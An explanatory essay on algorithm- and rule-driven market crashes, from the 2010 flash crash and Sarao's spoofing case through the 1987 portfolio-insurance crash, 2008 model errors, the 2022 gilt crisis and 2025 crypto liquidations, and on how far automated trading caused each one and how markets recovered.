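In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large sell orders slightly above the current price. The program moved the orders whenever the price came close, so that they would rarely trade, and later cancelled them. This is called *spoofing*. The orders make it look as though many people want to sell, which may lead others to lower their prices.

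According to the American authorities, Sarao's program's orders on 6 May were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini book. The program changed them more than 19,000 times before he cancelled them at about 2:40. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

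Navinder Sarao's conviction shows that he deceived other traders over several years, but not that he caused the crash, since neither offence requires proof of that. The spoofing charge can't cover the day of the crash, because the American law against spoofing took effect only in July 2011.

Since the orders from Sarao's program were designed not to trade, they could lower prices only by changing what other traders did. They were gone shortly before the steepest part of the fall, though they might already have discouraged buyers. He had also used similar orders on many other days without a crash. To show that he was a cause, someone would have to show how other traders responded to the false orders and that the market would not have crashed without them. Kirilenko and colleagues can't show this, because their data contain only completed trades. Sarao may have helped weaken the market, but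 the case that he was the main cause is poor.

### A trillion dollars, mostly on paper

The often-quoted loss of about $1 trillion comes from applying the fall in prices to every share in existence, including the great majority that nobody sold. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow closed 348 points down, which is a loss of about 3.2%. It had been down 3.9% at 2:42, just before its steepest five minutes, so someone who held all 30 Dow stocks from then until the close made a small gain.

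People who sold near the bottom had real losses. Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, said in September 2010 that the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders. She calculated that if these sold at an average of 10% below the closing price, the investors lost over $200 million. That illustrative estimate, which was not a count of actual losses, is about one five-thousandth of the headline figure of roughly $1 trillion.

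The cancellations helped only some of these sellers. If a share traded at $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15 because it was more than 60% below that price. A sale at $17 was 57.5% below, so it stood, and when the price recovered, the seller had lost $23 a share and the buyer had gained the same amount. Cancellation could also harm buyers. Someone who bought at $15 and resold at $30 would lose the purchase but still have to deliver the share.

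### Bostrom's reading

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of machines far more intelligent than humans. He concludes that simple programs can combine to produce effects nobody expected, and that a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed. In this case, the assumption was that high trading volume meant the market could absorb more sales.

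Bostrom adds that automation also helped end the crash. The exchange's trading pause was automatic because its designers foresaw that prices might move too fast for people to respond. He sees this as an early example of a broader need for safeguards that are set up in advance and act without waiting for a human supervisor.

The timing on the futures market supports his reading, since prices stopped falling when the exchange paused trading, although low prices might have drawn buyers back anyway. His reading fits the share market less well. Trading firms' own programs also stopped automatically there when prices moved too far. Unlike the exchange's pause, which stopped both buyers and sellers, this removed buyers while other people's orders continued to trade.

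## How often do algorithm-driven crashes occur, and how quickly do markets recover?

The 2010 crash mostly reversed within half an hour, but other markets have taken days to recover or stayed down for weeks. Four episodes, in shares, government bonds, currencies and cryptocurrencies, suggest that recovery depends more on how much investors have borrowed and who is available to trade with them than on how fast the programs trade.

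### August 2007: funds that held the same shares

A market-neutral fund buys shares its model rates as cheap and sells short an equal value of shares the model rates as expensive. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. If the whole market falls, the fund's gain on the shares it sold short roughly offsets its loss on the shares it owns.

From 6 to 9 August 2007, some of the most successful funds of this type reported record losses. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that a large fund or trading desk had to close a portfolio quickly, possibly because of a margin call. It would have sold the shares it owned, lowering their prices, and bought back those it had sold short, raising theirs. Any fund with similar positions would have lost money on both. For example, a fund with £10 million of its own money might own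 £40 million of shares and have sold another £40 million short. If the shares it owns fall 2% and those it has sold short rise 2%, it loses £1.6 million, or 16% of its own money, even if the market as a whole hasn't moved.

Khandani and Lo inferred this from a database of hedge fund results and a simulation of a simple strategy that bets on lagging shares to catch up with the others. According to CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research*, they put the losses at 5% to 30% in one month but called the evidence for a chain of forced sales largely circumstantial. The simulated strategy had become steadily less profitable since 1995 as more money flowed into hedge funds. Funds may have borrowed more to compensate, as Long-Term Capital Management and its imitators did before 1998.

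A later paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, identifies two bursts of selling. The first lasted 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August, and the second ran from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. A simulated market-making strategy lost money in the week of 6 August but made money before and after, which suggests that market makers suddenly withdrew their capital. The wider disturbance lasted from July until the end of the year.

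People had days to step in, so machine speed can't explain these losses, but forced selling can.

### October 2014: twelve minutes in US Treasury bonds

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the price of the ten-year US Treasury bond rose by roughly 1.4% and then lost most of the gain, the reverse of a flash crash. The bond's yield, the annual return that a buyer earns at the current price, falls when the price rises. It dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes and was back at 1.99% five minutes later.

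A move of 1.4% is large for the world's deepest government debt market, though it would be small for a share. The yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points that day. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, each time after major policy news. In 2014 the only notable news was a slightly weak report on retail sales, an hour before the jump. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), by staff of five American authorities, estimates that retail sales data this weak would normally lower the yield by about 0.02 points. The yield fell by 0.11 points in the first 25 minutes after the data came out.

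The staff had detailed records of trades and orders but found no single cause. Firms that trade with their own money, almost entirely by algorithm, normally accounted for more than half of the trading. While the price was rising, their share reached 73.5% in ten-year bonds and 68.4% in the related futures. Some of their algorithms kept offering to buy and sell, which probably helped the price move in small steps rather than large jumps. Others bought aggressively as the price rose and added to positions they already held. The firms' combined holdings barely changed, so the group total doesn't show either kind of behaviour.

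Liquidity was already low. Available orders in the ten-year bond had shrunk to about a fifth of the usual amount for that time of day, and for short periods banks offered almost nothing for sale. In the futures market, traders could see only the ten best price levels on each side of the order book. At about 9:39 the rising price brought several large sell orders into view, and the price began to fall at about the same time, although most of those orders never traded.

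### October 2016: the pound after midnight

The Bank for International Settlements' *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) describes a fall in the pound that began at about 12:07 a.m. London time, when few people trade the currency. The pound dropped from $1.26 to just under $1.25 in eight seconds. Thirty seconds later it traded at $1.1491, almost 9% below where it had started. At several moments, some platforms had no offers to buy pounds left.

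Much of the selling probably came from banks that dealt in currency options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell at an agreed price. Banks hedge these options by trading the currency itself, and the amount they need to trade can jump when the exchange rate crosses certain levels. Like portfolio insurance in 1987, this hedging can require more selling the further the price falls. Data from 12 of the most active banks show that hedging and customers' standing orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion, compared with the just over £2 billion that changed hands in ten minutes on the two platforms the investigators studied. The banks probably didn't sell the full £3.5 billion, but the amount they might have had to sell stopped growing at about the price where the pound stopped falling.

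Nobody has established who started the selling. The *Financial Times* article about Brexit that early commentary blamed appeared ten seconds after the fall began. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* reports that investment banks and other dealers made the fall worse by leaving the market.

By 00:20 the pound had regained about three-quarters of its loss. No institution important to the financial system lost a material amount. The losses of small traders are unknown because the banks' data don't include the brokers that automatically close retail customers' positions when their deposits run low.

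### October 2025: crypto exchanges close their customers' positions

Many crypto exchanges offer perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let customers bet on a price with leverage. Suppose a customer puts down $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin. A 10% fall would use up the whole deposit, so the exchange's program sells the position shortly before that point without asking the customer, which is called a *liquidation*. If the program can't find buyers in time and the price falls 14%, the loss is $1,400, and someone else must cover the extra $400. Exchanges keep insurance funds for such losses. As a last resort they use *auto-deleveraging*, which closes the profitable positions of customers who bet on a fall. A customer who made such a bet to protect other assets can lose that protection while prices are still falling.

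On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin then fell more than 14% from that day's high, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, and a smaller token, ATOM, briefly dropped from $4 to $0.001 on the Binance exchange. *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* reports that USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar that customers had used as collateral, fell to $0.65 on Binance, which led to further liquidations. insights4vc, in *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, counts 1.62 million liquidated accounts and says Binance alone spent about $188 million to cover bad debts.

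The often-quoted total of $19 billion in liquidations counts the full size of each position, not the amount lost. The customer in the example would lose $1,000 but add $10,000 to the total. An analyst quoted in PulseWire's *$19B Crypto Liquidations Didn’t Mean $19B in Losses* guessed that actual losses were between $1 billion and several billion.

It is also uncertain how well the total measures forced selling. CoinDesk's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* found that the value of open perpetual futures fell by $94 billion in a day, from $217 billion to $123 billion. Lower prices and customers closing their own positions could explain the gap between that drop and the liquidation total, but so could liquidations missing from the count. These figures come from data firms, fund managers and the trade press, and they deserve less trust than the official reconstructions of 2014 and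 2016.

Cryptocurrency prices did not recover within weeks. Miller (2025) reported in mid-November that the total value of cryptocurrencies was nearly 30% lower than on 6 October (*Crypto Liquidations Surpass $800 Million Amid Market Decline*). Other news during those weeks makes it hard to tell how much of that decline the liquidations caused.

### How the four compare

| | Share funds, 2007 | US Treasuries, 2014 | Sterling, 2016 | Crypto, 2025 |
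|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Probably one large forced sale | None found | Heavy selling, source unknown | News of a US tariff |
| Automation | Models chose the shares; share of automated trading unknown | Automated firms did about 70% of trading during the rise | Automated quotes and some automated hedging; share unknown | Exchanges closed positions automatically |
| Size | Funds lost 5% to 30% in a month | Price rose about 1.4% | Pound fell almost 9% | Bitcoin fell over 14%; some tokens far more |
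| Duration | Four days of record losses | 12 minutes | Under a minute to the low; disorder for up to 10 minutes | Less than a day |
| Recovery | Market making profitable again after the week; wider disturbance lasted months | Most of the move reversed in 5 minutes | About three-quarters regained in 12 minutes | Incomplete after five weeks |
| Who lost | Investors in similar funds | Mainly those who bought near the peak | Those who sold near the low; no major institution | Customers with leverage, and some whose winning bets the exchanges closed |

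The slowest of the four episodes, in 2007, did more lasting harm to the funds involved than the sterling crash did to any major bank. In both 2007 and 2025, many leveraged investors held similar positions, and a lender or an exchange could force them to sell. By contrast, leveraged funds in the Treasury market had closed many of their bets on higher yields during the two weeks before the jump. These four episodes were chosen because they were memorable, so they can't establish a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that the fastest crashes are the most harmful.

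### Small crashes happen every day

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very fast crashes and spikes. They counted a fall as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and dropped by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. Spikes had to meet the same conditions in reverse. The team found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 12 per trading day if the data cover six full years.

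Johnson and colleagues argue that programs alone set prices within a fraction of a second, because people can't react that fast. These programs must be simple to be fast, which leaves them few strategies to choose from, so many end up using the same one and trading in the same direction. In their model, the typical imbalance between buying and selling grows with the square root of the number of traders when strategies are plentiful, but in direct proportion to the number of traders when strategies are scarce. With 100 traders, the imbalance is about 10 when strategies are plentiful and 20 to 29 when only eight exist.

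The number of mini flash crashes is better established than their cause. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 of them from four turbulent months and traced about 68% to intermarket sweep orders. American rules protect the best price on each exchange, but not the next-best prices. A trader who sends a sweep takes the best price on every exchange and then continues down the order book of a single exchange, even if other exchanges have better prices further down. The price on that exchange can then collapse without programs reacting to one another. Golub and colleagues therefore blame the rules and the division of trading among many exchanges.

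Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) reached a similar view in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, which examined 5,529 mini flash crashes in the shares of large American companies during 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. Either a person or an algorithm could have placed such an order, and the data recorded times only to the nearest second. The finding weakens the claim that most of these crashes came from programs triggering one another, but it doesn't show that people caused them.

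Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and they suggested a hidden link between these tiny crashes and the financial crisis. The crisis may have caused the crashes. Braun and colleagues found that events surged in September and October 2008, when large orders became more common. They also found that Goldman Sachs, whose order book had many empty price levels, had 124 events that year, while Apple, whose book was full, had nine.

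Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded shares. A third of the 2021 total occurred on one day, 28 January, mostly in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, when rising prices force short sellers to buy. Two years with somewhat different sets of shares can't show a trend. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened just before the events, and the largest jumps tended to involve little trading, which suggests that the cause was thin order books rather than unusually large orders.

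Braun and colleagues followed the 100 trades after each of these tiny crashes. They found that prices recovered completely in fewer than 40% of cases and regained less than a fifth of the move in about 30%.

Larger events are much rarer, and no comparable count of them exists. The Bank for International Settlements' report on the sterling crash lists five other sharp currency moves between March 2011 and January 2016. Including the sterling crash, that is about one a year, but the list covers only selected events.

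None of these studies attributes a crash to learning systems or AI agents. Public trading data would rarely support such a claim, because it records prices and quantities but not what kind of program placed an order. Braun and colleagues note that the German exchange Xetra had introduced a label for algorithmic orders, while American markets had no equivalent. Even that label would not distinguish a fixed rule from a learned strategy, so an official finding that AI caused a crash would require access to firms' own records.

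### When many shares fall at once

High-frequency traders often help when a single share moves sharply. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that these traders on average absorbed the imbalance left by other traders during extreme moves, and found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused those moves. But when several shares made extreme moves at once, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

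FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* describes an earlier version of the study, which used NASDAQ data from 2008 and 2009. Themis Trading, a brokerage, objected that the data covered only one exchange and that the finding contradicted the regulators' account of the 2010 crash. The published result contradicts that account much less, since hundreds of shares fell together in 2010.

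Market makers with a formal duty to the market behave in much the same way. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity* (2026) finds that these market makers supply liquidity when selling is concentrated in one share but consume it when several shares fall, leaving slower traders to supply it.

The risk limits that make market makers withdraw when prices swing may also explain this difference. If a trader buys £1 million of each of 20 shares, the typical total gain or loss is about 4.5 times as large as for one share when the shares move independently, because gains and losses partly cancel, but 20 times as large when they all move together. A trader with a fixed risk limit must therefore hold far less when shares move together. Fast traders' good behaviour in thousands of single-share events is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave when the whole market falls.

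### What a quick recovery proves

Flash crashes have a good record of recovery partly because people classify falls that don't reverse, such as the one in October 1987, as ordinary crashes. A list of flash crashes therefore leaves out the worst cases. Still, the recoveries in 2014 and 2016 are evidence of resilience, because enough traders had the money and the willingness to trade at the distorted prices, and no authority had to rescue the market.

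In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank stopped holding down the franc's value against the euro, and the franc rose by about 41% in 20 minutes. It lost more than 60% of that gain in the next 20 minutes. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the Swiss National Bank steadied the market by supplying liquidity.

Investors can also lose money permanently even when prices recover, as small investors did in 2010 when their stop-loss orders sold near the bottom. Leverage increases these losses. If an asset falls 9% and then recovers completely, an investor without debt loses nothing, but one with leverage of 20 has no money left after the first 5%, and the broker sells the holding on the way down. If that investor is a bank or a large fund, its creditors may lose money too, even if the asset ends the day at its opening price.

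Liquidity can take longer to recover than prices, and in the Treasury market in 2014 it took about a week. The state of the market before a shock also matters. In the days before the sterling crash, a given increase in price swings widened the gap between buying and selling prices almost seven times as much at night as during the day, though that estimate is very uncertain. Traders would probably have absorbed the first sales more easily if the crash had started during the London afternoon.

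Past recoveries may make firms less willing to buy during the next crash. Many institutions told investigators that they were content to have left the sterling market, although they could have profited by buying at the low. If every firm sets its programs to leave sooner, there will be fewer buyers the next time prices fall. The Bank for International Settlements warns that a flash event might not correct itself, leaving prices at a level that economic conditions don't justify. A fall that lasts until evening can also force a new round of sales, because many lenders calculate margin calls at the end of the day and may never issue them if prices recover within minutes.

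## Have shared models and automatic selling rules ever damaged the wider economy?

The flash crashes of 2010, 2014 and 2016 cost some traders money but had no visible effect on jobs or output. Slower failures can do more harm because losses have time to reach the banks and funds that supply credit. The two most important cases are the October 1987 crash, when many funds followed the same selling rule, and the 2008 crisis, when many firms made the same mistake about mortgages.

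### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The Dow fell 31% in four trading days, including 22.6% on Monday 19 October. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), better known as the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. The commission used records of individual trades to work out who had sold.

Under portfolio insurance, a computer model set how much of a fund should be in shares at each level of the market. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million is meant never to drop below $80 million, so it holds shares worth four times the gap between its value and that floor. It starts with $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash. If shares fall 10%, the fund loses $8 million and the gap shrinks to $12 million, so the rule allows only $48 million in shares. The fund still has $72 million in shares and must sell $24 million of them,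 or 24% of its original value. The task force reported that typical models required sales of more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall.

Most programs sold index futures instead of shares. A fund that has sold futures gains when the index falls, which offsets the loss on its shares. Selling futures was faster and cheaper than selling shares, and several of the firms that ran the programs had no access to their clients' shares. Arbitrageurs who bought the futures sold shares in New York, so the selling still reached the share market.

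Funds managed between $60 billion and $90 billion under such rules, and they began Monday with a large backlog of sales from the week before. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday, but learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. That day, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding market makers' own trades. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of just under $21 billion traded.

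The rule added to the danger even before prices fell, because pension funds that adopted it typically bought more shares, expecting to be able to sell quickly if the market turned. The task force called this confidence an "illusion of liquidity". The fund in the example stays above its floor only if it can sell as prices fall. Futures fell 29% on 19 October, and if the fund couldn't sell any of its $80 million of shares during a fall that large, it would end the day with $76.8 million in total.

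### How much of the blame belongs to the rule?

Bad news started the fall. On 14 October the American government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and members of Congress proposed a tax change that made company takeovers less attractive. Other investors also sold heavily alongside the portfolio insurers. One mutual fund group accounted for roughly a quarter of New York's trading in the first half hour on Monday, as it raised cash for customers who were withdrawing their money. Other traders knew that the insurers would have to sell, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices. The insurers' rule partly caused these sales, because it made their selling predictable enough to bet on.

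The timing on Monday suggests that the insurers' sales can't explain the whole fall. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. they sold about $1.3 billion of futures, and the Dow lost 190 points. They sold slightly more slowly in the last hour and a half of futures trading, $660 million in all, but the Dow fell about three times as fast in its final 75 minutes. By then, delays in New York's order system had discouraged arbitrageurs from selling shares and buying futures. The futures fell far below the shares, and the gap scared off potential share buyers.

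Other official inquiries gave the rule a smaller role. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, blamed a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors in its *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988). The Chicago futures exchange's *Final Report* (1988) attributed part of the apparent gap between futures and shares to trading delays and out-of-date share prices. The exchange made its money from futures, so it had an interest in that conclusion, although the task force also found that stale prices misled arbitrageurs on Monday morning. Grundfest (1988), an SEC commissioner, compared the conflicting studies to a film in which every witness remembers a different event.

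Portfolio insurance very probably made the crash worse, but there is no reliable estimate of how much. It was mainly an American practice, and London shares were already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. But London was partly reacting to three days of falls in New York, to which portfolio insurance had contributed.

### Why no recession followed

The American economy kept growing in 1988, and the next recession didn't begin until July 1990. One reason is that the crash mostly erased gains that people had held for only a few months. The Dow ended 1986 at 1,896, rose to 2,722 in August 1987 and closed at 1,738 on 19 October, about 8% below where it had started the year. After recovering some of the loss the next day, it was about 3% below.

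Households owned about $3.2 trillion of shares directly or through funds, so a 31% fall cost them around $1 trillion on paper. By a common rule of thumb, people cut their annual spending by about four cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. That implies a cut of about $40 billion, less than 1% of American output at the time. A cut that size could slow an economy but would not normally start a recession.

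The losses also stayed largely with the people and pension funds that owned the shares, most of whom had not borrowed to buy them. No clearing house (the body that guarantees trades on an exchange) or major investment bank defaulted. Banks could therefore continue to lend.

On Tuesday, the day after the 1987 crash, two New York investment banks waited until late afternoon for about $1.5 billion in margin payments from the Chicago clearing house, while false rumours spread that the clearing house might fail. The task force that investigated the crash judged that a widespread credit breakdown had seemed "quite possible" for a time. Before the market opened that day, the Federal Reserve had promised to supply whatever liquidity the financial system needed, and in the afternoon large companies announced share buybacks. The crash shows that an automatic selling rule can help bring the credit system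 close to failure, but because the system received help, its survival is weak evidence that it would have survived alone.

### How many firms made the same mistake before 2008

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only after the layers below it were gone. Suppose the lower layers cover the first 20% of losses and a mortgage in default pays nothing. If 5% of borrowers default on average, the top layer looks very safe, but its safety depends on whether borrowers tend to default together.

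Banks and rating agencies often estimated this with a formula called the *Gaussian copula*, which the analyst David Li had applied to loan defaults in 2000. In a simple version, each borrower has a hidden score

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M represents conditions that all borrowers share, such as the housing market, and Z represents one borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A borrower defaults if X drops below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match the average default rate. The correlation ρ determines how much the shared conditions matter. For a very large pool, the chance that losses reach the top layer is:

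| Average default rate | With ρ = 0.05 | With ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 12% |

An analyst who enters 5% and 0.05 gets a chance of about 1 in 9,000. If the true values are 10% and 0.20, the chance is about 1 in 8. Neither input looks absurd, and there was little evidence against the lower values because American house prices had hardly ever fallen nationwide for a few decades. Banks then made the result more sensitive to the inputs by pooling risky layers from many mortgage pools and dividing them again. Those layers would all fail in the same housing slump, so combining a hundred of them gave much less protection than it seemed to.

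Credit ratings spread the error to firms that ran no model of their own. A pension fund could buy a bond because an agency gave it the top rating, and a lender could accept the bond as collateral for the same reason. American regulators also used the ratings, requiring a bank to have about $1.60 of its own money for every $100 of top-rated mortgage bonds, compared with $4 for ordinary home loans. A 2% loss on the bonds was therefore enough to use up the money required for them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis.

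Limits based on value at risk encouraged firms to buy in calm years and then sell at the same time afterwards. Trading desks could hold large positions while prices were calm, but if daily price swings then quadrupled, a desk at its limit had to sell three-quarters of its holdings. Many banks calculated their limits from the same recent prices, so the limits prompted them to sell at about the same time.

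### What the models don't explain

Bad models were only part of the problem. Some borrowers and brokers lied about incomes, and some lenders didn't check. Even a correct correlation formula would give a wrong answer if the average default rate was based on false applications, as the lower row of the table shows. Financial incentives also discouraged companies from correcting bad inputs. Many lenders sold their mortgages within weeks and lost little when borrowers stopped paying, and the banks that created the bonds paid the agencies that rated them.

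Losses from overpriced mortgages and dishonest loans stopped healthy companies from borrowing only because the financial system also relied on leverage and short-term funding. Investment banks financed long-term bonds partly through *repo*, a loan in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day. The lender advances slightly less than the security is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a haircut of 2%, a firm can hold £100 million of bonds with £2 million of its own money. If lenders raise the haircut to 10%, the same £2 million supports only £20 million of bonds, and the firm must sell the other £80 million, possibly before any of the mortgages behind the bonds have defaulted.

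Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and lenders then withdrew from firms whose losses they couldn't estimate. Banks that had lost money or feared for their funding cut their lending, and a severe recession followed across much of the world. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives shared models a limited role in the crisis. It compares the crisis with possible errors in AI models and describes a debt bubble that the collective mispricing of risk "partly fuelled".

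The models helped to hide how heavily firms depended on one housing market, so better models might have limited that exposure. But if the firms had carried little debt and had long-term funding, the same models would probably have caused large losses without a run on the financial system. People also chose the inputs, the bonuses and the amount of debt. The crisis is therefore good evidence that many firms making the same error can harm the economy, but only indirect evidence about delegating decisions to algorithms. Similar weaknesses persist. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) listed reliance on credit rating agencies among its concerns about risky company debt, along with high leverage and weak lending standards.

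### The British pension funds of September 2022

Even a simple rule can cause forced selling. Many British pension schemes had promised to pay fixed pensions for decades. The current cost of these promises rises when interest rates fall, so the schemes bought long-term government bonds, called gilts, which also rise in value when rates fall. Schemes used *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds, which held gilts with leverage, to protect themselves without putting all their money into gilts.

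On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and long-term gilt yields rose by more than a percentage point within days. An LDI fund might have held £100 million of gilts, with £25 million of that its own money and the rest borrowed. If a one-point rise in yields cut the price of those gilts by about 20%, they would be worth £80 million and the fund would have £5 million of its own money left. To return to its original leverage of 4, it would have to sell £60 million of gilts, three times its loss. Those sales would push yields up further, causing more losses and more sales.

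Higher yields also reduced the current cost of the promised pensions, so many schemes were no worse off over the long run, but they lacked cash that week. Some LDI funds had to ask dozens of schemes for money, and trustees who usually met every few months couldn't arrange it in time.

On 28 September the Bank of England began to buy long-term gilts. By 14 October it had bought £19.3 billion, which gave the funds time to raise cash and sell in an orderly way. It had sold the gilts by mid-January. Mortgage lenders withdrew many offers during the turmoil. The government's plans had already pushed interest rates up, so it's hard to say how much of that disruption the forced sales caused.

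Leverage limits and contracts drove these sales, and people carried out most of them. The case is strong evidence that simple rules can force many investors to sell at the same time, but it provides almost no evidence about computer trading. It also counts against the idea that slow decisions are safer, because slow trustees prolonged the shortage of cash.

### Zillow's house-buying model

The American property website Zillow bought houses directly from owners, at prices based partly on its own valuation algorithm, and tried to resell them quickly. In November 2021 it announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about 25% of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the previous quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

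A company can lose money this way even if its model is right on average. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and the model values one at $285,000 and the other at $315,000. The errors cancel out, but the first owner, who knows the neighbourhood, declines the offer and the second accepts, so the company buys only the house it has overvalued. Faulty forecasts make this worse when the market slows. The pricing model was not the only cause of the loss, because managers had also wanted to buy many more houses that year.

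The error hurt Zillow seriously, but the damage hardly spread. The company bought a small share of the houses sold in America, and other buyers could purchase the ones it needed to sell. No bank depended on Zillow for funding, and households didn't keep their savings there. Most of the harm fell on its shareholders and employees. Of the historical cases here, Zillow's is the most direct evidence that a pricing algorithm can fail, but it also involved the least harm to anyone outside the firm.

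### If many lenders share a flawed model

Automated lending could combine the kind of error Zillow made with the financial system's weaknesses in 2008. The Bank of England considers a scenario in which many firms build their credit models from the same open-source components or data. An unnoticed flaw could lead all of them to underestimate the same risk, charge too little for it and lend too much to the same borrowers. When the loans failed, important banks would lose money at the same time and might cut their lending to everyone else.

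Suppose ten banks each have £10 billion of loans and £500 million of their own money. A shared flaw causes an extra loss of 1.5%, or £150 million per bank, leaving each with £350 million. Each bank must then cut its loans by another £2.85 billion to return to its original leverage of 20. If only one bank has the flaw, its customers may find credit at the other nine. If all ten have it, total lending falls by £28.5 billion on top of the losses, more than a quarter of the original total. The arithmetic is the same as in forced selling, except that businesses and households lose credit instead of a market losing buyers.

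The banks could avoid some of this by raising new money or drawing on reserves that regulators let them use in bad times. In July 2026 the Bank of England kept one such reserve, the countercyclical capital buffer, at 2% for British lending so that banks could absorb unexpected losses without restricting credit.

A shared model can also shut people out of credit, even if the banks lose no money. If each lender wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants and the errors are independent, a good applicant who tries three lenders has a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all of them. If all three use the same flawed model, the chance is 10%. The Bank warns that households and businesses could lose access to services in this way, and that legal claims over bad decisions could add to lenders' costs.

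This scenario remains hypothetical. In April 2025 the Bank described the use of AI in credit risk management as still at an early stage overall, although some lenders already used machine learning to screen applicants, set prices and estimate losses. Regulators can check each lender's model, but if every model has the same flaw, the similar results may look like agreement between independent estimates.

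### Leveraged selling in 2026

Hedge funds have since taken a larger role in the gilt market. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* reported that they had borrowed about £100 billion against gilts by November 2025, the most since the Bank began tracking it in 2017. Many use this money to profit from small differences between the prices of gilts and gilt futures. A few funds with similar trades account for much of the risk.

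The conflict in the Middle East that began in late February 2026 tested them. Energy prices rose, and hedge funds that had bet on lower interest rates began to sell. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), their net borrowing through gilt repo fell by about 40% by mid-April, and their sales amplified some moves in gilt yields. Adjusted for the gilts' sensitivity to interest rates, selling was about three and a half times as fast in the 2022 crisis. Insurers and pension funds sold only about half as much by value before the Bank stepped in that year, but they did so in one week rather than a month, and their gilts were more sensitive to interest rates.

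This time the market kept working. Asset managers, insurers and pension funds were willing to buy, and money market funds, which lend cash for short periods, supplied record amounts. Margin calls on interest-rate contracts came to about £0.4 billion in the first days of the conflict, compared with around £13 billion in the 2022 crisis.

The Bank of England attributes the sales to changed expectations about interest rates rather than to algorithms. It also finds that trading firms use more autonomous types of AI mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk tasks. The episode is therefore evidence about leverage, not about a failure of automated trading.

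The funds still depend on short-term loans that lenders may refuse to renew. By late June, their net repo borrowing was back to around £85 billion. *Bank of England's Breeden Warned Hedge Funds' Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026) cites the IMF's October warning that leverage, similar trades and withdrawals by investors could force hedge funds to sell at the same time. The Bank is considering minimum collateral and wider use of clearing houses for gilt repo, and its preferred package is due in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026).

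### What turns a crash into a crisis

The size of a paper loss does not reliably predict the harm to the economy. American shares lost trillions of dollars after the technology boom ended in 2000, far more than the early losses on subprime mortgages in 2007 and 2008, yet the recession of 2001 was mild. Owners of technology shares had mostly borrowed little against them. Mortgage losses fell on highly leveraged banks and other lenders that had to renew much of their funding every few days.

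| Case | Role of algorithms | Losses at firms that supply credit | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Substantial: models set the sales, though people held some back | No major failure | No recession |
| 2008 | Partial: models helped firms underprice risk; people chose the inputs and the debt | Very large | Severe recession |
| British pension funds, 2022 | Slight: fixed limits and contracts | No major bank failed; the Bank of England bought gilts | Disruption to mortgages, hard to separate from the government's plans |
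| Zillow, 2021 | Substantial: a valuation model helped set offers | None of importance | None visible |
| Gilt selling, 2026 | Not established | No major failure reported | Some larger moves in gilt yields |

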